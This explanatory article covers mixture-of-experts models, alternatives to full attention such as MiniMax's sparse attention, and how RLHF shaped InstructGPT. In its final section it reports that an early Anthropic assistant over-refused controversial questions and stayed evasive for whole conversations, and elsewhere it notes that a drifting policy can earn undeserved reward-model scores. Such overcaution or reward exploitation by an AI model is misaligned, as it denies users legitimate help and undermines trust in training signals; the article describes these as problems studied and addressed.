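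A small learned component called a router chooses the experts for each token. It scores each expert by comparing the token's vector with a learned vector for that expert. The layer then runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores, which is called top-$k$ selection. In DeepSeek-V3, $k$ is 8.

Suppose there are four experts with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $k$ is 2. The layer runs the first two and divides their scores by the sum of 1.5, which gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If $u$ is the token's vector and $g_i$ the weight of expert $i$, the layer's output is

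$$h = u + \text{FFN}_{\text{shared}}(u) + \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} g_i\,\text{FFN}_i(u)$$

The shared expert in this formula processes every token, so the other experts don't each have to learn common skills. Some models don't have one.

Li (2026) notes in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, a survey he wrote with the help of OpenAI's Codex, that routing often depends on a combination of features such as a token's form, position, syntax and language. The word "expert" is therefore often misleading, because it suggests a specialist in mathematics or law.

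#### Load balancing

Without correction, a router can send too many tokens to a few experts, so the rest get little training and their parameters are wasted. Uneven loads also waste time, because the experts sit on different chips and all the chips have to wait for the busiest one.

The traditional solution is to add a penalty for uneven loads to the training loss, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek-V3 mostly relies instead on a bias for each expert, which the system adds to the expert's score when selecting the top 8 but not when calculating the weights. After every training step, the system lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises the bias of underloaded ones by the same amount. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

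A load spread evenly across experts in training may become uneven in use, since users may ask about different things from one hour to the next. While DeepSeek-V3 serves users, DeepSeek tracks which experts are busiest and puts extra copies of them on other GPUs, changing the selection about every ten minutes.

#### Communication between chips

In every mixture-of-experts layer, a token's vector has to travel to the chips that store its chosen experts, and the results have to travel back. During DeepSeek-V3's training, this communication would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek avoided most of the delay by processing one group of tokens while another was in transit.

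DeepSeek also changed the router. Its GPUs were in servers of eight, and connections within a server were over three times as fast as those between servers. It therefore limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The token's vector crosses the slower network once per server, and the faster links then pass it to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts. The drawback is that a token may not be able to use its best expert, because that expert may be on a different server from the four selected.

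Communication between GPUs also limits how fast a user can get an answer. For a system with one expert per GPU and a 50 GB/s network, Zhao and colleagues calculated that each of the 61 layers spends at least 242 microseconds communicating. That adds up to 14.76 milliseconds per token, or about 67 tokens per second. On Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 GPUs at 900 GB/s, the limit is about 1,200 tokens per second by the same calculation. Both limits are theoretical, and real systems are slower.

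### What Kimi K3 saves and what it doesn't

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Kimi lists 104 billion of them as active for each token. A dense model of the same size would use all 2.8 trillion, so the computation per token falls by a factor of

$$\frac{2{,}800}{104} \approx 27$$

The router selects only 16 of 896 experts, or 1.8%, but 3.7% of the parameters are active because parts such as attention and the two shared experts process every token.

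All 2.8 trillion parameters still have to be in memory, because the model might use any of them for the next token. K3 stores its weights in a 4-bit format, or half a byte each, so they take up about 1.4 terabytes. Holding them would take 18 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, not counting the KV cache. Kimi recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators.

Memory traffic doesn't fall by a factor of 27 either, at least when many people use the model at once, because different tokens use different experts. If 200 tokens were each sent to 16 of the 896 experts at random, they would use about 97% of the experts, and the system would have to fetch nearly the whole layer. Each expert would then process fewer than four tokens on average, so the chips would again spend most of their time waiting. A provider can fix this by serving many more users at once. DeepSeek's smallest unit for generating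 tokens with V3 has 320 GPUs, each holding one expert. Mixture of experts therefore suits companies with heavy traffic particularly well.

The 27-fold figure overstates the design's advantage, because nobody would choose a dense model of 2.8 trillion parameters as the alternative. Dense models that developers have trained are a better comparison. Zhao and colleagues put the compute for training DeepSeek-V3 at 250 billion operations per token, against 394 billion for a dense Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and 2,448 billion for Llama 405B. V3 therefore needed about 90% less compute per token than Llama but only about a third less than Qwen, and it scored higher than both families in DeepSeek's tests.

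### From awkward to common

The basic idea dates from 1991, when Robert Jacobs and colleagues combined several small networks, called experts, using a gate that weighted their outputs. Every expert ran on every input, so adding experts still added computation. A team led by Shazeer later made the gate select only a few experts. Li regards this as the decisive step because it let the model's total size grow while computation per token stayed roughly the same.

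Google scaled up the design with GShard in 2020 and the Switch Transformer in 2021. GShard had more than 600 billion parameters and trained on 2,048 of Google's AI chips. But these systems were difficult to run. Many limited how many tokens each expert could process, and when too many were routed to the same expert, the surplus tokens skipped it. Researchers also tried having each expert select its tokens, which balances the load exactly. That works poorly for chatbots because they produce text one token at a time, so the later tokens an expert would need to compare don't exist yet.

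Software has made these models much less awkward to train and run. MegaBlocks, a training library, handles uneven groups of tokens efficiently, so the system no longer has to drop any. DeepSeek published DeepEP, its code for moving tokens between GPUs. According to Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI Open Sources MoonEP Parallelism Library* (2026), a similar library that Moonshot released in July 2026 gives every GPU a predictable workload however the router distributes tokens. Kimi K3's recommended software includes the standard serving programs vLLM and SGLang, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, so a company can use the model without writing its own serving software.

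Faster connections between chips and hardware support for smaller number formats helped mixture-of-experts models spread. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones. Mixture-of-experts models benefit more from this saving than dense models do because they have so many parameters to store.

Published models showed that mixture-of-experts designs could work outside Google. Mixtral 8x7B, released by the French company Mistral, was a conventional mixture-of-experts model with an existing kind of router, and anyone could download and run it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that it matches the quality of Llama 2 70B with the computation of a 13-billion-parameter model, though it needs the memory of a 47-billion-parameter one.

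Later models have many more experts and use a smaller share of their parameters for each token. The figures below are mostly from Li.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Experts per layer | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2024 | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 8 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 160 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 256 | 8 |
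| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 128 | 8 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 384 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 | 16 |

Mixture of experts is now the usual choice for large open-weight models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a recent example with 375 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active. It reports that the model ranks first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and tool use, but does less well on advanced science. Results like these don't show how much the architecture contributed, because the models also differ in their training data and post-training.

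### DeepSeek's papers as a template

DeepSeek's reports give other developers enough detail to copy its designs, including the number of layers, the sizes of the vectors and experts, the balancing method and the training settings. Even DeepSeek found it too expensive to compare every option at full scale. Zhao and colleagues explain that it tested its techniques on small models first, then combined them in one large training run.

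The clearest sign of copying is in A.X K2, a model developed as part of a South Korean government project. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 61 layers, vectors of length 7,168, and 256 experts with an inner width of 2,048, of which the router selects 8, plus one shared expert. These numbers all match DeepSeek-V3's. The previous version of A.X K2 had 192 experts, so the developers moved towards DeepSeek's design. However, they used 64 attention heads instead of DeepSeek's 128, and cited the Kimi team's findings as one reason. Kimi K3 uses a modified form of DeepSeek's latent attention in 24 of its 93 layers.

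DeepSeek made some of its design choices to suit its chips. It used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 whose connections between GPUs were slowed from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s to comply with regulations. The rule limiting each token to four servers made sense on that hardware. A developer with faster connections who copied the rule would get less benefit for the same drawback, which is a small example of the hardware lottery.

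### Where dense models remain preferable

Dense models make the most sense when memory is scarce. A device with room for 8 billion parameters can run a dense model that uses all of them for each token, or a mixture-of-experts model that uses perhaps 1 billion. The mixture-of-experts model would be faster, but the dense model would probably give better answers. The same applies to a company that wants to run a model on one GPU.

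However, local use doesn't always favour dense models. With a single user, the system only has to fetch the experts that the current token needs, so a mixture-of-experts model can be fast if the machine has enough cheap memory to hold the rest. Zhao and colleagues report that the full DeepSeek-V3 runs at almost 20 tokens per second on a server that costs about $10,000 and has a consumer GPU. They also report nearly 20 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V2 on a PC with a suitable AI chip, where a dense 70-billion-parameter model would typically produce fewer than 10.

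A service with moderate traffic has enough users that their tokens use most of the experts, but too few to keep each expert busy. It also has to pay for chips to store parameters that are idle most of the time. A dense model of moderate size may be cheaper for such a service, even if it needs more arithmetic per token.

Dense models are also simpler to adapt. Training a mixture-of-experts model further on a narrow subject can change which experts the router selects and upset a balance that took trillions of tokens to establish. Li considers it an open question how best to keep routing stable during post-training. A dense model has no router, so a small team adapting one avoids the problem.

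## Why do developers adopt, drop and return to alternatives to full attention?

Full attention lets each token draw on every earlier token, but on long texts it uses more computing resources than any other part of a transformer. Sharing or compressing keys and values reduces this use without removing access to earlier tokens. Other designs save more by giving up some of that access. The Chinese developer MiniMax built its early models around one of these designs, returned to full attention in October 2025, and adopted a different alternative in June 2026.

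### Finding one detail in a long text

Suppose a user gives a model 200,000 tokens of old letters and asks for a locker code. One letter, 190,000 tokens before the question, gives the code as 7316. With full attention, the model compares the current query with all 200,000 stored keys, so the code's tokens can get most of the attention weight however far back they are. The model repeats this comparison in every head and layer for each token of the answer.

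Sparse attention reduces computation by comparing each query with only some of the earlier tokens. The simplest form is a sliding window, which covers only the most recent ones. A window of 2,048 tokens cuts the comparisons by 99%, and the layer can discard older keys and values. But the locker code is far outside the window, so the query can't reach it directly. Successive layers can pass information forward from one window to the next, but the model would have to pass the code forward before the question about it appears.

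Newer kinds of sparse attention choose which tokens to read for each query. They usually keep the whole KV cache because a later query may need any part of it, so they save computation and memory traffic more than storage. The model can read the code exactly if it selects the right letter, but otherwise the code stays in memory and has no effect on the answer.

Linear attention does away with the growing cache. Each head keeps a matrix $S_t$ of fixed size and updates it with every token. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives the update for Lightning Attention, the version in MiniMax's early models. The second equation shows how the current query reads the matrix:

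$$S_t = \gamma S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

The number $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly old information fades. Applying the update repeatedly gives

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} \gamma^{\,t-s}\,(k_s^{\top} q_t)\, v_s$$

This looks like attention without the softmax, but the model stores only the running total, not the separate terms. With keys and values of length 128, that total is a matrix of 16,384 numbers, as many as a KV cache holds for 64 tokens in one head. Its size is the same whether the text has a thousand tokens or a million.

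The locker code can be lost through decay or interference. If $\gamma$ is 0.9999, the code's weight after 190,000 tokens is about 6 billionths. If $\gamma$ is 0.99999, the weight is a more useful 0.15, but most of the other letters are also still in the matrix. At most 128 128-dimensional keys can be perpendicular to one another, so with thousands of stored tokens the query also picks up values that belong to other keys. The model may retrieve the fact that the letters mentioned a locker but get the digits wrong.

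State space models come from the mathematics of systems that change over time, but they have much the same strengths and weaknesses. In Mamba-2, a well-known example, the update looks like the one above except that the decay $\gamma_t$ depends on the current token. The model can therefore learn to keep its state almost unchanged while reading irrelevant letters. In small experiments that changed only the attention mechanism of a Llama 2 model, *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) found that Mamba-2 was clearly more accurate than plain linear attention and much closer in accuracy to ordinary attention. Still, Mamba-2 has a fixed-size state and must select what to keep in it before processing the question.

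### Recall experiments in 2023

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gap between attention and its rivals came from this kind of recall. They trained 17 language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the same data. The main rivals were gated convolutions, which mix tokens with learned filters. A filter gives each earlier token a weight that depends on its distance, and the filter is the same for every text.

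The team looked for places where a model could predict a token by recalling an earlier pair of tokens. For example, if "Tim Rice" appears in a text and "Tim" appears again later, the next token is probably "Rice". They counted only pairs that were rare in the training data, so a model couldn't do well by memorising them. These tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap between attention and gated convolutions.

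The results use perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Among models with about 360 million parameters, the attention model scored 1.98 on the recall tokens and Hyena, a gated convolution, scored 3.83. On all other tokens they scored almost the same, at 10.62 and 10.75. An attention model with 70 million parameters did better at recall than a Hyena model 20 times its size.

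These results were surprising because gated convolutions had perfect scores on artificial recall tests. Those tests involved recalling one item per text, at a fixed position, and used a tiny vocabulary. Arora and colleagues wrote a harder test with several items at varying distances. They also proved that gated convolutions need longer vectors to solve it as the text grows, while attention doesn't.

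Hybrids that applied sparse attention at positions chosen from the text closed 97.4% of the gap with full attention. The other figures are now mostly outdated, because later designs such as Mamba-2 adjust their updates to the text, which fixed filters can't do. But hybrids have since become common.

### Hybrid architectures

A hybrid usually combines layers that do different jobs. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) describes two examples. Jamba has 32 layers, repeating a pattern of three state space layers, one attention layer and four more state space layers. Only the four attention layers need a growing KV cache, so the cache is an eighth of the size it would be if all 32 layers used the same attention. Those four layers can attend to the whole text, including the locker code. RecurrentGemma-2B has proportionally more attention layers, 8 out of 26, but each attends only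 to the latest 2,048 tokens, so none of them can look the code up directly.

The position of the attention layers also matters. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) reports that models with about a billion parameters did better with full-attention layers spread through the stack than with those layers grouped at the start or end. Other hybrids mix mechanisms within a layer. Hymba, for example, runs attention heads and state space heads side by side.

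### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax-Text-01, an early MiniMax model, alternated Lightning Attention with full attention, and the company's reasoning model M1 also used Lightning Attention. When M2 came out with full attention in all 62 layers, users asked why the company had gone backwards, and MiniMax (2025) answered in a blog post.

The main reason was a weakness that benchmarks had not detected. Text-01's hybrid design had scored as well as full attention on the tests then in use, which covered general knowledge, mathematics and long documents. At larger scale, it was clearly worse at complex multi-hop reasoning, or combining facts from different places. In the locker example, one letter might describe the code as the year Anna's brother was born, a second might name the brother, and a third might give his birth year. A model with a small chance of losing any one fact has a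 larger chance of answering wrongly, because it needs all three.

MiniMax then developed substitute tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But the company couldn't tell whether those tests would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses that nobody had tested for.

Serving software was another reason. In theory, linear attention takes less compute than full attention after a few thousand tokens, but many linear designs spent much of their time waiting for data from memory, even in training. They were also more sensitive to rounding when the system stored numbers in fewer bits. M1 had already run into serious precision problems during reinforcement learning.

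Two common ways of saving computation also suited the KV cache better. With prefix caching, a provider processes a shared opening, such as the same set of letters, once and reuses the result for many requests. A KV cache has a separate entry for each token, so the system can reuse the entries for the part that two requests share. A linear state combines everything up to one point in the text, so the system needs a copy saved at the point where the shared part ends. In speculative decoding, which DeepSeek also uses, the model checks guessed tokens. If it rejects a guess, the system can delete that token's entry from a KV cache, but it has to restore an earlier version of a linear state.

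Raschka, who had no part in the project, points out in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that these are limits of particular implementations and don't have to apply to every efficient design. MiniMax agreed that the software problems seemed solvable. It based its decision on what it could ship in 2025, and predicted in the same post that linear and sparse attention would become more useful as texts grew longer.

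### The sliding-window experiments

MiniMax also tried mixing full and sliding-window attention in M2. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that the team continued pretraining several versions for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The published scores show how ordinary tests can miss a weakness. The full-attention model scored 85.5 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the sliding-window version scored 85.6, while both scored 60.3 on a mathematics test.

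The hybrid fell behind on longer texts. When the models had to pick out the most common words in a text, both scored 99 at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens full attention scored 90 and the hybrid 72. On a test that asks for several planted details like the locker code, full attention scored 99 at 128,000 tokens and the hybrid 93.

After further training on example answers, the hybrid's results on shorter tasks were mixed. It did better on one test of following instructions and two tests of using tools, but worse on most of the coding and search tasks. MiniMax found that the hybrid fell clearly behind in agent work that ran beyond 32,000 tokens.

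MiniMax argued that heads specialised in looking up earlier text form early in pretraining and hardly change in later training. Putting a sliding window on such a head removes tokens it has learned to rely on. The experiment is therefore better evidence against converting a finished model than against training a hybrid from the start. It also provides little evidence about Lightning Attention, whose problems with multi-hop reasoning MiniMax described without publishing comparable scores.

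Another developer, Xiaomi, got better results from sliding windows. Softmax weights must add up to one, so an attention head assigns all its weight even when no token is useful. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes adding a learned "attention sink" that can absorb this weight. With it, sliding-window hybrids matched or beat models that used full attention throughout. MiniMax had said that its own problem had nothing to do with attention sinks. Both reports may be right, since the models were trained differently, but either one alone would give a misleading impression of the design.

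### Testing a new architecture before scaling it

Comparing architectures on small models saves compute, but MiniMax's experience suggests that the results don't reliably predict which architecture will work best at full size, because its small hybrids had also done well on benchmarks. Changing the training data can also reverse a result, and the company warned that this could happen within a month.

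Even measuring a known weakness can be expensive. Suppose two models each solve about half the tasks in a benchmark. If their results are independent, a team needs about 5,000 tasks for a 2-point difference to be twice the standard error, and four times as many for a 1-point difference. A team can afford to run that many multiple-choice questions, but not that many tasks in which a model works on a software project for an hour.

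M2's full-attention version scored 54.7 on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test with 500 tasks, and the sliding-window version scored 50.2. If each version was run once, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, so chance could easily explain much of it. The 18-point gap in picking out common words is far stronger evidence of a real difference, but that task is less like what users do.

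MiniMax's later work on sparse attention is another case where a pilot result did not hold in a larger model. In a 10-billion-parameter pilot, the component that chooses which tokens to read worked best when it also contributed to the layer's output. In a 109-billion-parameter model with a better start to training, this contribution was unnecessary.

### How M3's sparse attention works

MiniMax released M3 with its own design, MiniMax Sparse Attention, and a limit of 1 million tokens, about five times M2's. As Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, explain, the design divides earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small "index branch" has its own queries and keys and uses them to score every earlier token. Each block $b$ then gets the score of its best token:

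$$M_b = \max_{j \in b} \frac{q^{\text{idx}} \cdot k^{\text{idx}}_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{idx}}}}$$

The layer selects 16 blocks, always including the one with the current token, and applies ordinary attention to the 2,048 or fewer tokens in them. The letters in the locker example would fill about 1,560 blocks, and the model could read the code if the block containing it were among the 16. Scoring each block by its best token helps, because an average would dilute one strong match with 127 irrelevant tokens. Each group of query heads also makes its own selection, so the block has several chances to be selected.

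The index branch can't learn from next-token prediction alone, because a small change in its scores usually leaves the selection, and therefore the loss, unchanged. So MiniMax trains it to match the main attention's weights. The model uses full attention at the start of training, because the index branch's selections are still nearly random then.

For a text of $N$ tokens, the ratio of computation in full attention to computation in the sparse design is

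$$\frac{2H_q d_h N^2}{H_{kv}\, d_{\text{idx}} N^2 + 4H_q d_h N \times 2048}$$

MiniMax's test model has 64 query heads ($H_q$), 4 heads with their own keys and values ($H_{kv}$), and a head size ($d_h$) of 128. If the index vectors also have 128 numbers, the ratio at about a million tokens is 28.4, matching the published figure. Almost 90% of the remaining computation then goes to selecting which tokens to read. The index branch still scores every token, so its work grows with the square of the text's length, and the saving cannot exceed a factor of 32 with these settings.

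### M3's speed and accuracy

The two sets of speed claims for the design are both for texts of a million tokens. The first comes from Lai and colleagues, who compared sparse and full attention in the 109-billion-parameter test model on Nvidia's H800 chips. The second, in NVIDIA's *Deploy Long-Context Reasoning and Agentic Workflows with MiniMax M3*, compares M3 with M2, and SemiAnalysis attributes similar claims to MiniMax's description of the model.

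| Comparison | Computation per token | Reading the prompt | Generating an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test model, sparse against full attention | 28.4 times less (attention only) | 14.2 times faster | 7.6 times faster |
| M3 against M2 | 20 times less | 9 times faster | 15 times faster |

The test model gives better evidence about sparse attention than the comparison between M3 and M2, because its two versions have the same heads and run on the same chips. The speed-up is smaller than the saving in computation partly because selecting and collecting blocks takes time. M3 and M2 differ in many other ways, and M2 accepts at most 192,000 tokens, so its users could not have run the million-token case. M3's advantage should be smaller at the lengths M2 accepts.

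The test model performed about as well with sparse attention as with full attention. Lai and colleagues trained one sparse version from scratch and made another by converting a full-attention model for the last 400 billion of its 3 trillion training tokens. On MMLU, full attention scored 67.0, the version trained from scratch 67.2 and the converted one 66.8. The converted version did worse on some tests, such as the coding test HumanEval, where it scored 57.9 against 61.0.

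After more training on long texts, the converted model scored 98.9 at retrieving planted details from 128,000 tokens, compared with 96.6 for full attention. It scored 96.8, a point behind full attention, on following a chain of variables through the text, a task closer to the multi-hop reasoning that had caused problems before. It also scored about 2 points lower on finding and ranking relevant passages. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that some gap in long-text retrieval remains. Their main quality tests stop at 128,000 tokens, an eighth of the length at which they report the speed-ups.

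### What changed between M2 and M3

Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, is also one of the researchers behind M3's sparse attention. MiniMax published an explanation of the M2 decision on its website on Sun's behalf, titled *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

The most important change was that M3's design keeps every key and value and chooses among them, whereas Lightning Attention compresses old text into a fixed-size state and a sliding window cuts it off. With M3's design, a head that has learned to look up distant text can keep doing so. This may explain why converting a model to sparse attention worked when converting one to sliding windows had failed.

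Keeping the cache also made the software easier to write. The serving program vLLM supported M3 on the day of its release, including prefix caching and speculative decoding. vLLM already managed the cache in blocks, so its developers could store M3's keys and values in the usual way after setting the block size to M3's 128 tokens. They still had to write new code for scoring and selecting blocks, and for checking several guessed tokens at once. MiniMax thus avoided much of the software problem with linear attention that it had described in 2025.

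MiniMax also found a faster way to process prompts. Its new code takes each block in turn and gathers all the queries that selected it. The more obvious method, fetching the selected blocks for one query at a time, fetches popular blocks repeatedly. The team estimates that the change raises the number of operations per byte of memory traffic from about 16 to 85, which makes much better use of the chip.

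Demand for processing long texts also grew. An agent working on a software project may accumulate hundreds of thousands of tokens of code, instructions and earlier results, and sparse attention saves more as the text gets longer. Evaluation improved less. MiniMax ran a larger controlled comparison and included more long-text tests, but still relied partly on MMLU and other benchmarks that had failed to reveal Text-01's weakness.

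### How common hybrids have become

Tan and colleagues used their inventory of model releases to count hybrids. All but one of the releases came with enough information to classify.

| Period | Classifiable releases | Hybrids | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024–2025 | 25 | 9 | 36% |
| 2026, to 22 September | 27 | 17 | 63% |

"Hybrid" here covers models that combine full attention with a sliding window, sparse attention, linear attention or state space layers. M3 counts as a hybrid because a few of its layers use full attention and the rest use sparse attention, although every layer retrieves individual tokens through a softmax. The 26 hybrids don't represent 26 independent decisions, since successive releases from one company often share most of a design.

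Alibaba and DeepSeek also changed their attention designs. Alibaba's Qwen models went from full attention to a mixture of full and linear attention, and one recent version combines linear with sparse attention. DeepSeek moved from latent attention in every layer to sparse versions of it, and then to combinations of compressed and sparse attention.

Tan and colleagues compared eleven open-weight models that score highly on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The models fall into four groups.

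| Attention design | Models |
|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | K2-Horizon |
| Full attention in some layers, sliding window in the rest | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
| Sparse or compressed attention in most or all layers | DeepSeek-V4 Pro, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3, MiniMax-M3 |
| Linear attention in most layers, full or sparse attention in the rest | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash, three Qwen3.8 models |

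All eleven keep some way of retrieving individual earlier tokens. But five use linear attention, the approach MiniMax gave up in 2025, in most of their layers. Their developers evidently found its problems manageable, at least when combined with enough retrieval layers. MiniMax's reversal is therefore poor evidence that linear attention can't work in a leading model.

The rise from 36% to 63% isn't a reliable estimate for the whole industry, because the sample is hand-picked and leaves out closed models with undisclosed designs. Developers with unusual designs may also be more likely to publish them. The comparison also doesn't show that the hybrid design causes hybrids' high scores.

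### Is the transformer being replaced?

Many developers of open-weight models have already stopped using full attention in every layer. In Kimi K3 and the larger Qwen3.8 models, about three quarters of the layers use a running state instead of attention over individual tokens. This is a form of recurrence, which the original transformer was designed to avoid.

But these models keep the transformer's general layout, and some of their layers still use queries to look up individual earlier tokens. Developers have varied how often the model does this, how many tokens it examines and how it stores them. On the public evidence, they have changed parts of the transformer but kept its core. A leading model that could reliably find the locker code without token-by-token retrieval would be good evidence that the transformer was being replaced, but none of the eleven models is built that way.

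MiniMax's changes also suggest that developers are only fairly weakly locked in to one type of attention. The company trains a new model for each generation, so it could go from full to sparse attention in eight months. Existing tools still influenced its choice, since Lai and colleagues say they chose sparse attention partly to reuse as much software and hardware as possible.

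## How did training on feedback become the usual way to shape a model's behaviour?

Post-training can change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing its architecture. When a user asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, OpenAI's GPT-3 replied with three more requests for stories. InstructGPT, which has the same architecture, wrote the story. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explained in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the difference came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Other developers soon adopted the method and have since replaced much of it.

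### The three stages of RLHF

Researchers first developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games, and later used it to train language models to summarise text. OpenAI then used it to train InstructGPT on the much wider range of requests that its customers sent.

In the first stage, called supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the pretrained model to imitate those answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label its data, and its training set for this stage had about 13,000 prompts.

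In the second stage, people compare answers that the model has written, and the developer trains a reward model, also known as a preference model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer. If $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected, the loss is

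$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the reward model gives the person's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training reduces the loss, so it raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

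InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 comparisons. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for its largest model, because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person rates these answers. If $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model from the end of the first stage, training tries to maximise the average of

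$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. If training has made an answer ten times as likely as it was at the start and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, which the answer's extra reward has to offset.

The penalty matters because the reward model has only learned to score answers like those that people compared. A model that drifts far enough can produce strange answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The penalty also discourages the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

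### InstructGPT's gains and losses

OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Adding examples to GPT-3's prompt to show it how to follow instructions reduced that share to 71%.

Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so InstructGPT had learned more than the tastes of the people who trained it. But the test used prompts from OpenAI's customers, who mostly wanted help with writing and brainstorming. It measured how useful the answers were for those tasks, and didn't show that the small model had as much knowledge as the large one.

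The results on safety were mixed. In tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but the advantage disappeared without that instruction. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. It was also no less biased than GPT-3 on the two tests OpenAI used.

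RLHF also made the model perform worse than GPT-3 on two tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), a test of choosing sensible continuations (HellaSwag), and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax".

They reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning. While the model learned to earn a higher reward, it was also trained to predict text from GPT-3's original training data. This adds a term to the objective, $\gamma \log \pi(x)$, averaged over pretraining texts $x$, where $\gamma$ sets the term's weight.

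The mixture reduced the declines in score on every test and did not much change labellers' preferences. With it, InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but stayed behind on DROP, translation and a newer version of SQuAD. The team also tried a simpler remedy, increasing $\beta$ to keep the model closer to its starting point, but this lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD.

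### A safety method that improved the product

OpenAI made InstructGPT the default in its developer service in January 2022, after a trial of more than a year. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product.

Developers had reason to train on feedback even if they didn't care about safety. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of even a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers' tasks, doing more of this training was more cost-effective than building a bigger model.

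The main alternative at the time was to train on academic datasets with instructions attached, such as FLAN and T0. These datasets favour tasks with answers that are easy to grade, but about 57% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to models OpenAI had trained on FLAN and T0 almost four times out of five.

ChatGPT made the commercial value of RLHF more obvious. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who wrote a textbook on RLHF, credits the method with ChatGPT's direct, conversational answers and helpful, concise style, which made ChatGPT a product people could use every day. A competitor that skipped RLHF would have had to sell a chatbot that was harder to use.

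The commercial motive also affected which parts of safety spread first. During training, OpenAI's labellers put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm, and the company left refusals for later work. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions was perhaps its greatest limitation. OpenAI relied on content filters, reviews of customers' applications and monitoring to deal with misuse.

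This explanation is an inference from InstructGPT's results, since nobody can test whether RLHF would have spread if it had made products worse. Publishing the method probably helped too. But OpenAI itself expected developers to be less likely to adopt an alignment technique that made models worse at tasks people care about.

### Written rules in place of human labels on harm

Anthropic trained an early assistant on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The company traced this to its crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasion. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a model's judgements, based on 16 written principles, but kept the human labels for helpfulness.

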